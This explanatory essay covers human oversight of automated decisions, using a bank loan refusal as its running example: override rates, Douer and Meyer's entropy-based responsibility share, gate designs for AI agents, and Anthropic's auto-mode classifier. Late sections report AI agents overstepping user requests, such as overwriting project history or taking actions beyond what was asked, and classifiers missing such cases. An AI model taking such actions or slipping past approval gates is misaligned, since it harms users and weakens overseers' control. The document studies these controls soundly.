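In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the forecasts of trained clinicians with those of simple formulas, for outcomes such as success in training or return to prison. In about twenty studies, the formulas nearly always did as well or better. Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas were clearly more accurate than the experts in 63 studies, roughly equal in 65, and clearly less accurate in 8. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) looked at hiring and found that expert assessments had a correlation of 0.28 with later job performance, compared with 0.44 for a formula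 that combined the same information.

A formula gives a fact the same weight each time. An expert may notice more facts but combine them inconsistently, for example when tired. In Grove's review, experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. This casts doubt on the idea that the loan officer should phone the applicant. He might learn about the employer's mistake, but he might also be swayed by liking the applicant's voice.

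Meehl saw an exception, which became known as the broken-leg problem. A formula might predict with high confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula can't include every such fact, because most are too rare to appear in the data. Meehl worried that people think they see such exceptions too often, and so depart from the formula far more than they should.

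Suppose a program's recommendations are right in 80 files out of 100, and an officer reverses ten of them on a hunch that is no better than chance. He will probably spoil eight good recommendations and fix two bad ones, which leaves 74 right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, his overrides help only if more than half of the recommendations he reverses were wrong, so he must be much better than chance at finding the bad ones.

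The employer's letter would meet that standard. On the earlier figures, lending to someone with a 12% risk costs the bank 1,080 euros on average, and refusing her costs 880. If the letter means that her risk is no higher than that of a similar applicant with no late payment, about 6%, lending costs 540 euros and refusing costs 940. In that case, an officer who reads the letter and approves the loan saves the bank 400 euros on average. If her score had been 40%, one letter would probably not have been enough to justify lending.

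Studies of how people override in practice are less encouraging. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The more often managers overruled the test, the sooner their hires tended to leave. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined American bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate how each judge's overrides compared with the algorithm's recommendations. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of these did no better than if they had picked cases at random.

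The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. Compared with the rest, they seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic events. So some people can recognise when a fact the algorithm lacks should change the decision. If an organisation could identify these people, it would have a case for letting them override the algorithm and asking the others to refer difficult files to them, although this would be hard to explain to the others.

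The Wisconsin trial appears to contradict this, since the algorithm there would have done worse than the judge. But the two studies concern different courts and algorithms, and "accuracy" depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. It is probably safest to conclude that a reviewer's value varies a great deal and has to be measured locally. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found the same variation when they combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

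As models improve, then, more reviewers will make good forecasts worse. That is a serious argument against putting an officer at step six only to improve accuracy. But Meehl's comparison works only where everyone agrees on which outcome to predict, and the credit committee never said that default was the only thing that mattered.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Lawmakers usually respond to concerns about an algorithm by requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green argues that such requirements can do more harm than having none. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be meaningful.

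His first point is that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, largely for the reasons the experiments suggest. His second, more original point is that the promise of oversight lets an agency adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise have defended, and makes the public feel safer than it should. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the official who reviewed the output, even though that official had the least influence over the system. At the bank, the officer's signature would make the scoring model acceptable and allow others to blame the officer for its mistakes.

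Green would put the burden of proof on agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that an algorithm was appropriate for the decision at all and that the planned oversight worked in practice. The public could then review this justification before the agency went ahead.

One reply is that improving accuracy is only part of the human's job. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish several roles for a person in an automated system, including correcting errors, giving reasons, taking responsibility, treating the applicant with respect and slowing the process down. An officer who never improves on the score could still be worth having if he listens to the woman and explains the refusal. Crootof et al. agree with Green that lawmakers often add a person without deciding which of these roles the person has, and that he may then perform none of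 them well. The reply is fair, but it doesn't justify keeping the officer who presses "confirm", because he hasn't spoken to anyone.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and would design institutions to account for this. He draws on measures that democracies use for officials they don't fully trust, such as limited terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. A modest version would require a second officer to agree before any refusal. Two tired officers may still make the same mistake, particularly if they read the same summary.

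The newer legal tests also answer part of Green's objection. The ICO's criteria require more than having a human involved. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* notes that the regulator repeated in November 2026 that some human involvement does not necessarily take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions. But an organisation that meets the criteria avoids those rules, so it has a strong incentive to appear to have a meaningful reviewer, and none of the five criteria requires evidence that reviewers catch mistakes.

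Green's demand for such evidence seems the most useful part of his argument, and a bank could meet it without waiting for legislation. It could slip some old files into the officers' queue, including some refusals it already knows to be wrong, and count how many of those the officers reverse. If they reversed only two out of twenty, the bank would not be justified in telling the applicant that a person had reviewed her case.

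## Measuring how much of a decision was the person's

Laws that require meaningful human involvement seldom say how to show that it took place. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green points out that such policies all reject rubber-stamping but give no standard for deciding whether any other arrangement is meaningful.

On 19 November 2026, Colorado's Department of Law adopted rules for a state act on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Staney (2026) quotes the main provision in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. If a program scores or ranks a person and the organisation looks at the result before or while deciding, the state presumes that the result materially influenced the decision. To rebut this, the organisation needs evidence that the decision-maker analysed substantial other information and had enough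 time, expertise and authority to do so. It can also cite decisions it made against the program's output.

Colorado's act covers lending, although National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) notes that a federal court order restricts enforcement for now. People who receive an adverse decision can ask for a human review where that is commercially reasonable. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, the reviewer must be someone who "does not default to system output". Enforcing that requirement will take a way to distinguish a reviewer who defaults to the output from one who has checked it and agrees.

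### Overrides and minutes

The easiest number to collect is the *override rate*, the proportion of cases in which a person departs from the machine's recommendation. An officer who confirms all forty of his files has an override rate of zero. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI models that write and test software, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing its work, regardless of the official process.

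If an officer confirms every recommendation over a long period, it is hard to dispute that he is missing mistakes. If 5% of the bank's recommendations are wrong and he confirms all 800 he sees in a month, he has let through about 40 mistakes. A single batch of 40 files is much weaker evidence, because there is a 13% chance that it contains no mistakes. Only mistakes he could have found should count against him, so failing to foresee a borrower's divorce should not.

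A high override rate doesn't prove much either, since an officer who reverses recommendations on a hunch will mostly overturn good ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading correction rates alongside reviews of individual cases. This matters more under Colorado's rules, which give organisations a reason to have some overrides on file. An officer could produce those overrides by approving every twentieth case the system recommends refusing, without reading it.

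Review time has a similar weakness. A very short time can rule out a real review, as with the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each claim, but a long one may only mean that the officer left the file open while doing something else. Averages can also hide that some people's cases got less attention than others. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its research on recruitment, describes a tool that labels job applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

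Suppose she has 40 applicants and spends ten minutes on each of the 10 greens and ten seconds on each of the others. Her average is more than two and a half minutes, which seems reasonable, but the median, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses, is ten seconds. An employer could also report the times separately for each colour, which would show that the people facing rejection got only ten seconds each.

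### Entropy and the officer's share

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a more ambitious measure, based on how much uncertainty about the final action remains once someone knows everything the machine contributed. Its main example is an autonomous weapon, but the method applies to any system in which people and machines share a task.

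The measure relies on *entropy*, which expresses in bits how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result that is certain in advance has zero. If a bank refuses 95 applicants out of 100, someone who always guesses "refused" will rarely be wrong, so the entropy is only 0.29 bits. Entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possible results, where p is the probability of each result.

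Douer and Meyer define the human's share as:

share = H(action | machine's information) / H(action)

H(action) is the entropy of the final action. The numerator is the entropy that remains once you know what the machine measured, concluded and recommended. The share is 0 if the machine's information completely determines the action, and 1 if the action is independent of that information.

Suppose the bank's program recommends refusal in half of all cases, and the officer departs from its advice 5% of the time in each direction. He still refuses half of the applicants overall, so H(action) is one bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict his action with 95% confidence, which leaves:

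0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) = 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286

His share is therefore about 0.29. The same calculation gives these results for other officers, if the recommendation is all that the machine provides:

| How often the officer departs from the advice | His share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% of the time | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

The last row follows from the definition, although it looks odd. An officer who always does the opposite of what the program recommends is as predictable as one who always follows its recommendations.

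The share also depends on the mix of cases. If the program recommended refusal for 90% of applicants instead of half, the officer who departs from its recommendation 5% of the time would have a share of 0.49, because his actions would be less uncertain even before the recommendation was known. A bank therefore can't use the share to compare two officers who handle different kinds of application.

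The full definition takes account of the score as well as the recommendation, which can make a large difference. Suppose an officer approves everyone who scores between 10% and 12%, against the program's advice. His share is zero, because anyone who knew the scores could predict all his decisions, though he would seem to contribute something if judged by the recommendation alone. Zero seems right for what he added to each file, but it leaves out his choice of a more generous cut-off, which may be his most important judgement of the year.

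### Careful agreement and coin tosses

Suppose an officer reads every page, phones every applicant and concludes each time that the program was right. His share is zero, the same as that of a colleague who never opens a file. A third officer who tosses a coin for each applicant has a share of 1, because his decisions don't depend on the program. Most applicants would prefer the first officer to the other two.

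The coin scores so well because Douer and Meyer explicitly assume that the combined system contains no random noise, so whatever the machine's information leaves unexplained must come from the human. But a coin flip is random noise, and so is the inconsistency of a tired officer who would decide the same file differently in the morning.

They also say they are measuring *causal responsibility*, a person's actual contribution to the outcome, as distinct from *role responsibility*, the duties others hold that person accountable for. The careful officer exercised judgement, but it made no difference to the result.

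A bank could distinguish an officer who reads the files from one who doesn't by having both record a decision before they see the program's. If the program refuses half of all applicants, an officer who guesses without reading will match it only about half the time, so frequent agreement is evidence that the officer read the files. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) both recommend recording a decision first. National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026) reports that one standard under consideration in August would have accepted such a record as evidence against the presumption of influence.

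But the officer has to do the whole job himself, so the bank saves little of his time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also suggests less time-consuming measures, such as making reviewers give reasons whether they agree or disagree, and auditing a sample of the cases where they agree.

### Predicted, measured and felt shares

Douer and Meyer's model predicts that a person's share of a decision falls as the machine improves. They compare person and machine by *detection sensitivity*, a standard measure of how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart. For a rational person with the same priorities as the machine, the share drops below 20% once the machine's sensitivity is more than double the person's. Extra effort doesn't change this unless it makes the person better at the task.

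Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the prediction on 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer than good ones, but the lengths overlapped, and the overlap was larger for half of the students. A red or green light showed whether an automatic system had classified the item as good or defective. Each student made 100 decisions with a weak system, which classified 69% of items correctly, and 100 with a strong one, which classified 87% correctly.

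| Task | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Easier | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close, except for students who had the hard task and the strong system. Those students overestimated their own ability and contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. A regulator who required reviewers to contribute a minimum share could therefore make decisions worse.

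In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two strong systems. With the one from the first experiment, their share was 43%, again far above the predicted 12%. The other system had the same sensitivity but was set to let almost no defective items through, so it also rejected 65% of the good ones. The model predicted that people should rely on it much less, because its settings gave the two kinds of mistake different weights than they did, and their share did rise to 85%. The same could happen at the bank, where an officer who thinks wrongful refusals are worse than the risk manager does has a reason to depart from the recommendations, even if the bank's model predicts default better than he can.

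The students also rated their own contribution. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares. But the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on what they had contributed. The students learned after every decision whether they had been right. Loan officers may wait years for such feedback or never get it, so their sense of their own contribution could be much less accurate.

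Other people may overestimate how much of a decision was the person's. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) found that participants gave another person more responsibility than they gave themselves, even when the automation had dictated everything the operator did. The experiments with the rectangles showed no such gap once the researchers put both ratings on a common scale, so the evidence is mixed. If the tendency is real, a manager who investigates a bad refusal will tend to blame the officer too much.

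### One refusal

All these shares are averages over many decisions, but the woman with the late payment wants to know about one. Entropy can't measure the officer's share in a single decision, because one event doesn't reveal how often the officer would have acted differently. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two measures to use instead.

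One measure compares the officer's final estimate of her risk with what he would have estimated from the machine's information alone and from his own alone. He scores 0 if his final estimate matches the machine-only one, 1 if it matches the one from his own information, and 0.5 if both sources would have led him to the same figure. This treats careful agreement better than the average measure does, because an officer who investigates and independently reaches the program's answer gets half the credit instead of none. The bank will rarely know these estimates unless he wrote them down at the time.

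The other substitute measures how reasonable the officer's action was, given what he knew. The score is e^(−d), where d is the cost of his action minus the cost of the best available one, so the best action always scores 1. On the earlier figures, an officer who has read the employer's letter expects lending to cost the bank 540 euros and refusing to cost 940. If he refuses anyway, d is 0.4 in thousands of euros and he scores 0.67, but in hundreds of euros d is 4 and he scores 0.02. Somebody therefore has to choose the scale, and that choice determines how large a mistake must be to count as unreasonable.

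### Three places for a person

A bank can calculate a share only after it has recorded many decisions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) instead examines what a person's answers could change, given the design of the system. It uses the *oracle machine* from the theory of computation. This is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source (here, a person) and continue with the answer. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. This gives three main designs, shown here with examples from the bank.

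| Design | Equivalent in the theory | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Total function | The program refuses her unless the officer stops it, and he can't turn the refusal into an approval |
| Endpoint action | Many-one reduction | The program prepares the file and asks once, "approve or refuse?", and his answer is the result |
| Involved interaction | Turing reduction | The program asks why she paid late, recalculates, asks about her savings, and continues for as long as it needs to |

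The loan officer at step six is formally in the middle row, but if he confirms everything, the process works as though he were only monitoring it. Chiodo and colleagues read the SCHUFA case this way, as an endpoint design that the courts treated as monitoring. They think current law focuses too much on the last step and want it to encourage involved interaction, in which the officer can question the program's assumptions before it makes a recommendation.

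A program could in principle replace twenty yes-or-no questions with a single choice from a list of 1,048,576 options, one for each of the 2²⁰ possible sets of answers. Logically, that would turn an exchange into an endpoint action, but no officer could use the list. Chiodo and colleagues accept this, and they also warn that long exchanges bring problems such as fatigue.

It is also hard to check which design a bank uses. A program could ask pointless questions, ignore the answers or even reverse them. An auditor could change some answers and see whether the results change. A change would show that the answers affect the results, but no change may just mean that the auditor picked files where they made no difference.

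### Explaining a refusal and answering for it

Chiodo and colleagues find a trade-off between these designs. Involved interaction breaks one large opaque calculation into several smaller ones and leaves a record of questions and answers, which makes the result easier to explain. But each additional answer makes it harder to tell whose answer caused the result. An endpoint action makes it easy to name the person who decided but hard to explain what led up to the decision.

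Suppose one officer tells the program that the late payment had no good excuse, and another tells it to ignore the December bonus. Either answer alone would have led to a refusal. The record fully explains the refusal, but each officer can truthfully say that the bank would have refused the woman whatever he had answered. Chiodo and colleagues call the trade-off unavoidable, which may be too strong. In many cases a single answer will decide the outcome, and if the software is deterministic, the bank can find that answer by changing one at a time and rerunning the file.

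A clear answer about who was responsible can also be unfair. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned the driver with only 0.2 seconds left, which is roughly a human reaction time. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. Criminal and civil liability fell on the driver, not on Uber, although Chiodo and colleagues list failures in the software, the warning and the company's safety culture.

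They suggest that courts could learn from British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had exposed them to it. Nobody could prove which exposure had caused the disease, so the courts divided liability in proportion to exposure. Dividing the blame for a wrongful refusal in the same way, using Douer and Meyer's share, would protect an officer who had no real chance to change the result, which is one of their aims. But an officer who could have opened the file and didn't bother would also have a share of zero, so he could reduce his liability by reading less.

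## Building the boundary into software

Records of how an officer decided come too late to help the applicants he has already refused. Some designers prefer to build the division between human judgement and machine execution into the software, so that the bank cannot send a letter until a rule permits it or a person approves it. Most of their designs are for *AI agents*, programs in which a language model uses other software to carry out tasks such as sending emails or making payments.

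### From intent to action

The designs vary, but most follow roughly the same five steps. Suppose the bank lets an agent handle loan applications.

1. Intent. The credit committee writes down what the agent may do. It may approve loans of up to 10,000 euros to people who score 10% or less, and it must not contact anyone except the applicant.
2. Proposal. A language model reads the woman's file and proposes an action, such as sending her a refusal letter.
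3. Check. Ordinary code compares the proposal with the committee's conditions.
4. Authorisation. If the conditions don't settle whether the agent may go ahead, the proposal waits for a named person, such as a lending manager.
5. Action. A separate program sends the letter and records who or what allowed it.

The check and the authorisation together form a *gate*. Everything the language model sends must pass through the gate, so the bank can stop a bad proposal without knowing how the model arrived at it.

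AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has sold a gate of this kind since March 2026. It intercepts each request from an agent to another program and checks it against rules in Cedar, a language for writing policies (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Customers can also write their rules in ordinary language, which software converts to Cedar. Somebody should check the converted rules, because the conversion can involve the same kind of choice as coding "irregular income".

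### LERA and intent-driven computing

Liu objects that most automated systems act unless somebody stops them. LERA would reverse this with a "Default-Block" rule, under which nothing can happen until a judgement has unlocked it. One part of LERA, the judgement layer, assesses whether an action should go ahead but has no power to act. The other part, a gate, blocks every route to action until it receives a valid signal from the judgement layer. Liu compares this to a circuit breaker, since no current can flow until someone closes it.

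The bank's process already works much like this. The refusal letter doesn't go out until the loan officer presses "confirm". A gate can verify that he pressed it, but not that he read the file. Liu accepts this limit and says LERA deals with whether a judgement has authority over the action, not whether it is correct.

Liu also deliberately leaves open who or what does the judging. Liu wants responsibility to stay with people and doesn't allow the system to do the judging itself, but the judgement layer may use algorithmic analysis. Connecting a scoring model to the gate would go against the proposal's purpose, but a bank could argue that another company's model was not part of its system.

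In intent-driven computing, McCann gives judgement no special position. Programs can perform any calculation, but their programming language has no command that directly sends, pays or deletes anything. They can only produce requests. Separate software checks each request against a policy and records the decision in a ledger. Each record includes a digital fingerprint that depends on the previous record, so an auditor can detect later changes.

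LERA would require the bank's staff to make a judgement before the bank acts on any application, even an easy one. Under McCann's design, staff would see only the requests that the policy sends to them, so most of the judging would happen when somebody writes the policy.

### What has been proved

Liu proposes LERA with two axioms: action depends on permission rather than capability, and action must follow from a judgement. Liu offers no working software, proof or test.

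McCann has built a working language and proved 454 theorems about the design, all checked by computer. They establish, among other things, that:

- no effect occurs unless the policy check has allowed it
- every request adds exactly one record to the ledger
- the policy check always finishes
- if one program calls another, the second program's requests also go through the check.

The first result is less surprising than it sounds, because only one rule in the language produces effects, and that rule includes the check. The achievement is designing a usable language that works this way.

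The proofs in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) assume that the operating system, the hardware and several other pieces of software work correctly. McCann compared the proved version of the check with the running one on more than 70,000 random inputs and found no disagreements, although an earlier comparison had exposed a bug. The proofs also leave out systems that control something continuously, so they would not apply to a program that steers a car.

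In McCann's case study, a simulated agent handled 200 customer refund requests. It attempted 847 actions, of which the policy allowed 423, denied 312 and sent 112 to a person. McCann then replayed the actions with a refund limit of $1,000 instead of $500 and found that 89 of the denied ones would have gone through. The replay can't show whether those refunds would have been right.

### Rice's theorem

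McCann checks requests rather than whole programs because of a theorem that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. It implies that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a certain property, unless the property is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do. The theorem applies to what a program does rather than how it is written, so it is still easy to check whether a program's text contains the word "refuse".

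Suppose a company sold the bank a checker that could determine, for any program, whether it would ever send a letter without approval. The bank could then use the checker to find out whether some other program, P, ever finishes:

1. Write a new program that first runs P, with any letters from P switched off, and then sends one unapproved letter.
2. If P finishes, the letter goes out. If P runs for ever, it doesn't.
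3. Give the new program to the checker. Its answer about the letter reveals whether P finishes.

But no program can determine, for every P, whether P finishes (the *halting problem*, which goes back to Turing), so the checker can't exist.

This still allows many useful checkers. A checker can be right about many programs and reject any that it can't verify, though this means rejecting some harmless ones. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) accepts that several imperfect checks together can be safe enough for many purposes. The theorem also doesn't apply if the agent can do only a limited number of things, but checking them all may take too long. By McCann's formula, an agent with three tools, ten possible settings for each and five steps could have up to 10^15 sequences of actions.

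Intent-driven computing avoids the theorem because its gate checks only each request, which is a finite piece of data, and doesn't have to predict what a program will do. For example, code can quickly determine whether the recipient of a letter is the applicant. Designers can also restrict the language they use to write the rules. Google describes its Common Expression Language (CEL) as deliberately not Turing-complete, meaning that it can't express every program. A CEL rule can't change data, and checking it takes time proportional to its size.

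The written conditions may still not capture what people want. The credit committee presumably doesn't want the bank to refuse anyone unfairly. A gate can check that the woman's score is above 10% before a refusal goes out, but not whether her late payment ought to count against her. Nobody has managed to write a condition that separates fair refusals from unfair ones. If someone had, the gate could probably check it, so Rice's theorem isn't the obstacle here.

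The gate cannot fully check some requests. If an agent asks to run a script, the gate can easily check whether the policy permits scripts, but it cannot, in general, determine what a particular script will do, because the script is itself a program.

### Six months of cash

A poster at a 2026 workshop of AAAI, an AI conference, gives an example that combines a precise condition with vaguer ones. A finance director lets an agent approve spending if the firm has at least six months of *runway*, meaning its cash would last that long at the current rate of spending. The agent must refer the decision to her "if marginal" and must never use optimistic forecasts when the runway is below eight months.

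An AI agent proposes to spend $50,000 on marketing and estimates the runway at 6.2 months, based on third-quarter projections. Code compares that figure with a six-month minimum and allows the payment. As a second check, a language model reads the agent's reasons, classifies the projections as an optimistic forecast, and sends the proposal to the director.

Even the first condition is ambiguous, because the director never specified whether the firm must have six months of runway before or after paying for the marketing campaign. If the firm has $620,000 and spends $100,000 a month, its runway is 6.2 months before the payment. Afterward it would have $570,000, or 5.7 months. The code should also take its figures from the accounts rather than from the agent. If the projections are wrong and the firm actually spends $110,000 a month, it has only 5.6 months even without the campaign.

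The word "marginal" needs interpretation, so the designers added a language model, which brings judgement back into the gate. They sensibly limited the model to turning the code's approvals into referrals or refusals, and it can't reverse either of those decisions when the code makes them. However, whenever the model finds nothing marginal, the payment goes ahead without the director. A learned model has then settled a question that she left open, which a strong ban forbids.

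She could avoid this by defining "marginal" as six to eight months of runway. Code could then apply the rule and send her the marketing proposal without using a language model. It would also send her a $40 order for printer paper unless she added an exception for small purchases. She would probably need more exceptions, much as the bank did when it tried to define a good excuse for paying late.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, accept that many such boundaries will be uncertain. They define an agent's *delegation envelope* as the set of actions it may take without asking. An agent that rebooks business trips might be allowed to choose a domestic flight in the same cabin if it costs at most $200 more. If the conditions are less clear, a model estimates the probability that the action meets them, and a more serious action needs a higher probability. For example, if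 the threshold is 90% for drafting a refusal letter and 99% for sending it, an estimate of 95% might allow the bank's agent to draft the letter but not send it.

This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but it puts a score and a cut-off inside the gate, and somebody has to be responsible for both. Armesto and Kolb also note that checking each action separately isn't enough. For example, a firm might let someone draft or approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test any of these ideas.

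The policy in AWS's gate can now also use the results of checks for harmful content, sensitive information and hidden instructions that try to hijack an agent, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). These checks are less clear-cut. For example, a simple comparison of two numbers can't settle whether a text is harmful.

### Making people decide beforehand

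Software can also keep judgement out of the gate by requiring people to settle more questions before the agent starts. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026) proposes software that can't continue past certain points without a person's contribution. Its example is a research method in which people sort texts into categories. A language model may suggest categories, but a person has to accept, change or reject them. A second model, which applies the categories, can't start until people have discussed and validated the final set.

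The bank could similarly block its scoring program until a lending manager had signed the current definition of default. This would involve a person when an important choice is made, instead of at the end of the process. Lehle and Kaesmayr haven't tested whether their design improves anyone's work, and a manager could sign a definition as carelessly as an officer presses "confirm".

People may also prefer not to decide in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond the user's request. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a model had not already allowed, including all seven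 excessive ones. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things.

| Group | Excessive actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about one |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 60% | 40% |
| Model decided which actions needed approval | 54% | 46% |
| Set rules in advance | 40% | 67% |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so it had decided little in advance. It then approved most of the excessive actions it was asked about. Yan's experiment doesn't establish why, but people who have set a rule may feel they have already dealt with the risk.

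The result calls for some caution because Yan recruited extra people for the third group without assigning them at random, and the difference between the third and second groups was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People may also welcome an action that goes beyond their request. In the third group, all 31 people who had to decide whether the assistant could phone the airport to confirm a flight allowed it.

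### Approval requests in coding agents

Much of the evidence about step four, authorisation, comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

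Most commands are harmless, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, since people also approve because they are tired or under pressure to deliver.

To test whether human approval stops dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk.

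Developers do lose files in practice, though. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage by agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a developer who approves a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code that script contains.

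The people in Yan's first group did much better than Anthropic's testers, although they had no software background. They had only 18 requests to answer, and each described the action in plain language. That may explain part of the difference, but the actions were also different.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited, so a gate that prompts for approval more often can work less well. Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. If a gate prompts for every command, a developer late in a long session catches about 5% of the dangerous ones. If it prompts so rarely that the developer still catches 17% of the dangerous commands they are shown, as they would early in a session, it needs to flag only 30% of the dangerous commands to do equally well, since 0.3 × 17% is about 5%. Neither gate would be good enough if a person were the only safeguard.

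### Letting a classifier authorise

Anthropic's solution, auto mode, is to ask people much less often and let a *classifier*, a model that labels actions as safe or risky, decide instead. It became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. Fixed rules allow actions that only read or search. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because developers can review them afterwards. Most other actions, including most commands, go to the classifier.

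The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. In tests of an earlier version, this step wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. A second, slower check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%, but let more dangerous actions through. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decisions go back to the user.

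The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. In a harder test, which used 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted, the earlier version missed about nine, or 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

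In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might tell the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes, and the agent might overwrite the project's history. Whether the instruction covers that is the same sort of question as whether a payment is marginal. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

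Auto mode therefore keeps the gate but lets a learned classifier authorise most commands. It would break both a strong ban and a weak one, because no person makes the final decision on those commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large, and a ban that forced developers to approve each command themselves would probably make their work less safe. However, the comparison is with typical users. Anthropic accepts that the classifier may be worse than someone who reviews every action carefully, and still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

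Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to carry out individual actions. They may reject many plans because they want something different, so the gap doesn't prove that they catch more mistakes in plans. But a plan at least gives them something to decide. The bank could likewise ask a lending manager how its agent should treat people whose employers paid them late, which would probably be a better use of his time than approving forty letters.

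## Enforcing a ban on machine judgement

Some judges, health insurers and soldiers must follow rules that reserve certain judgements for people, although no law stops a software developer from letting a classifier approve commands. Where such a rule exists, someone has to check whether it is being followed.

### Three rules in force

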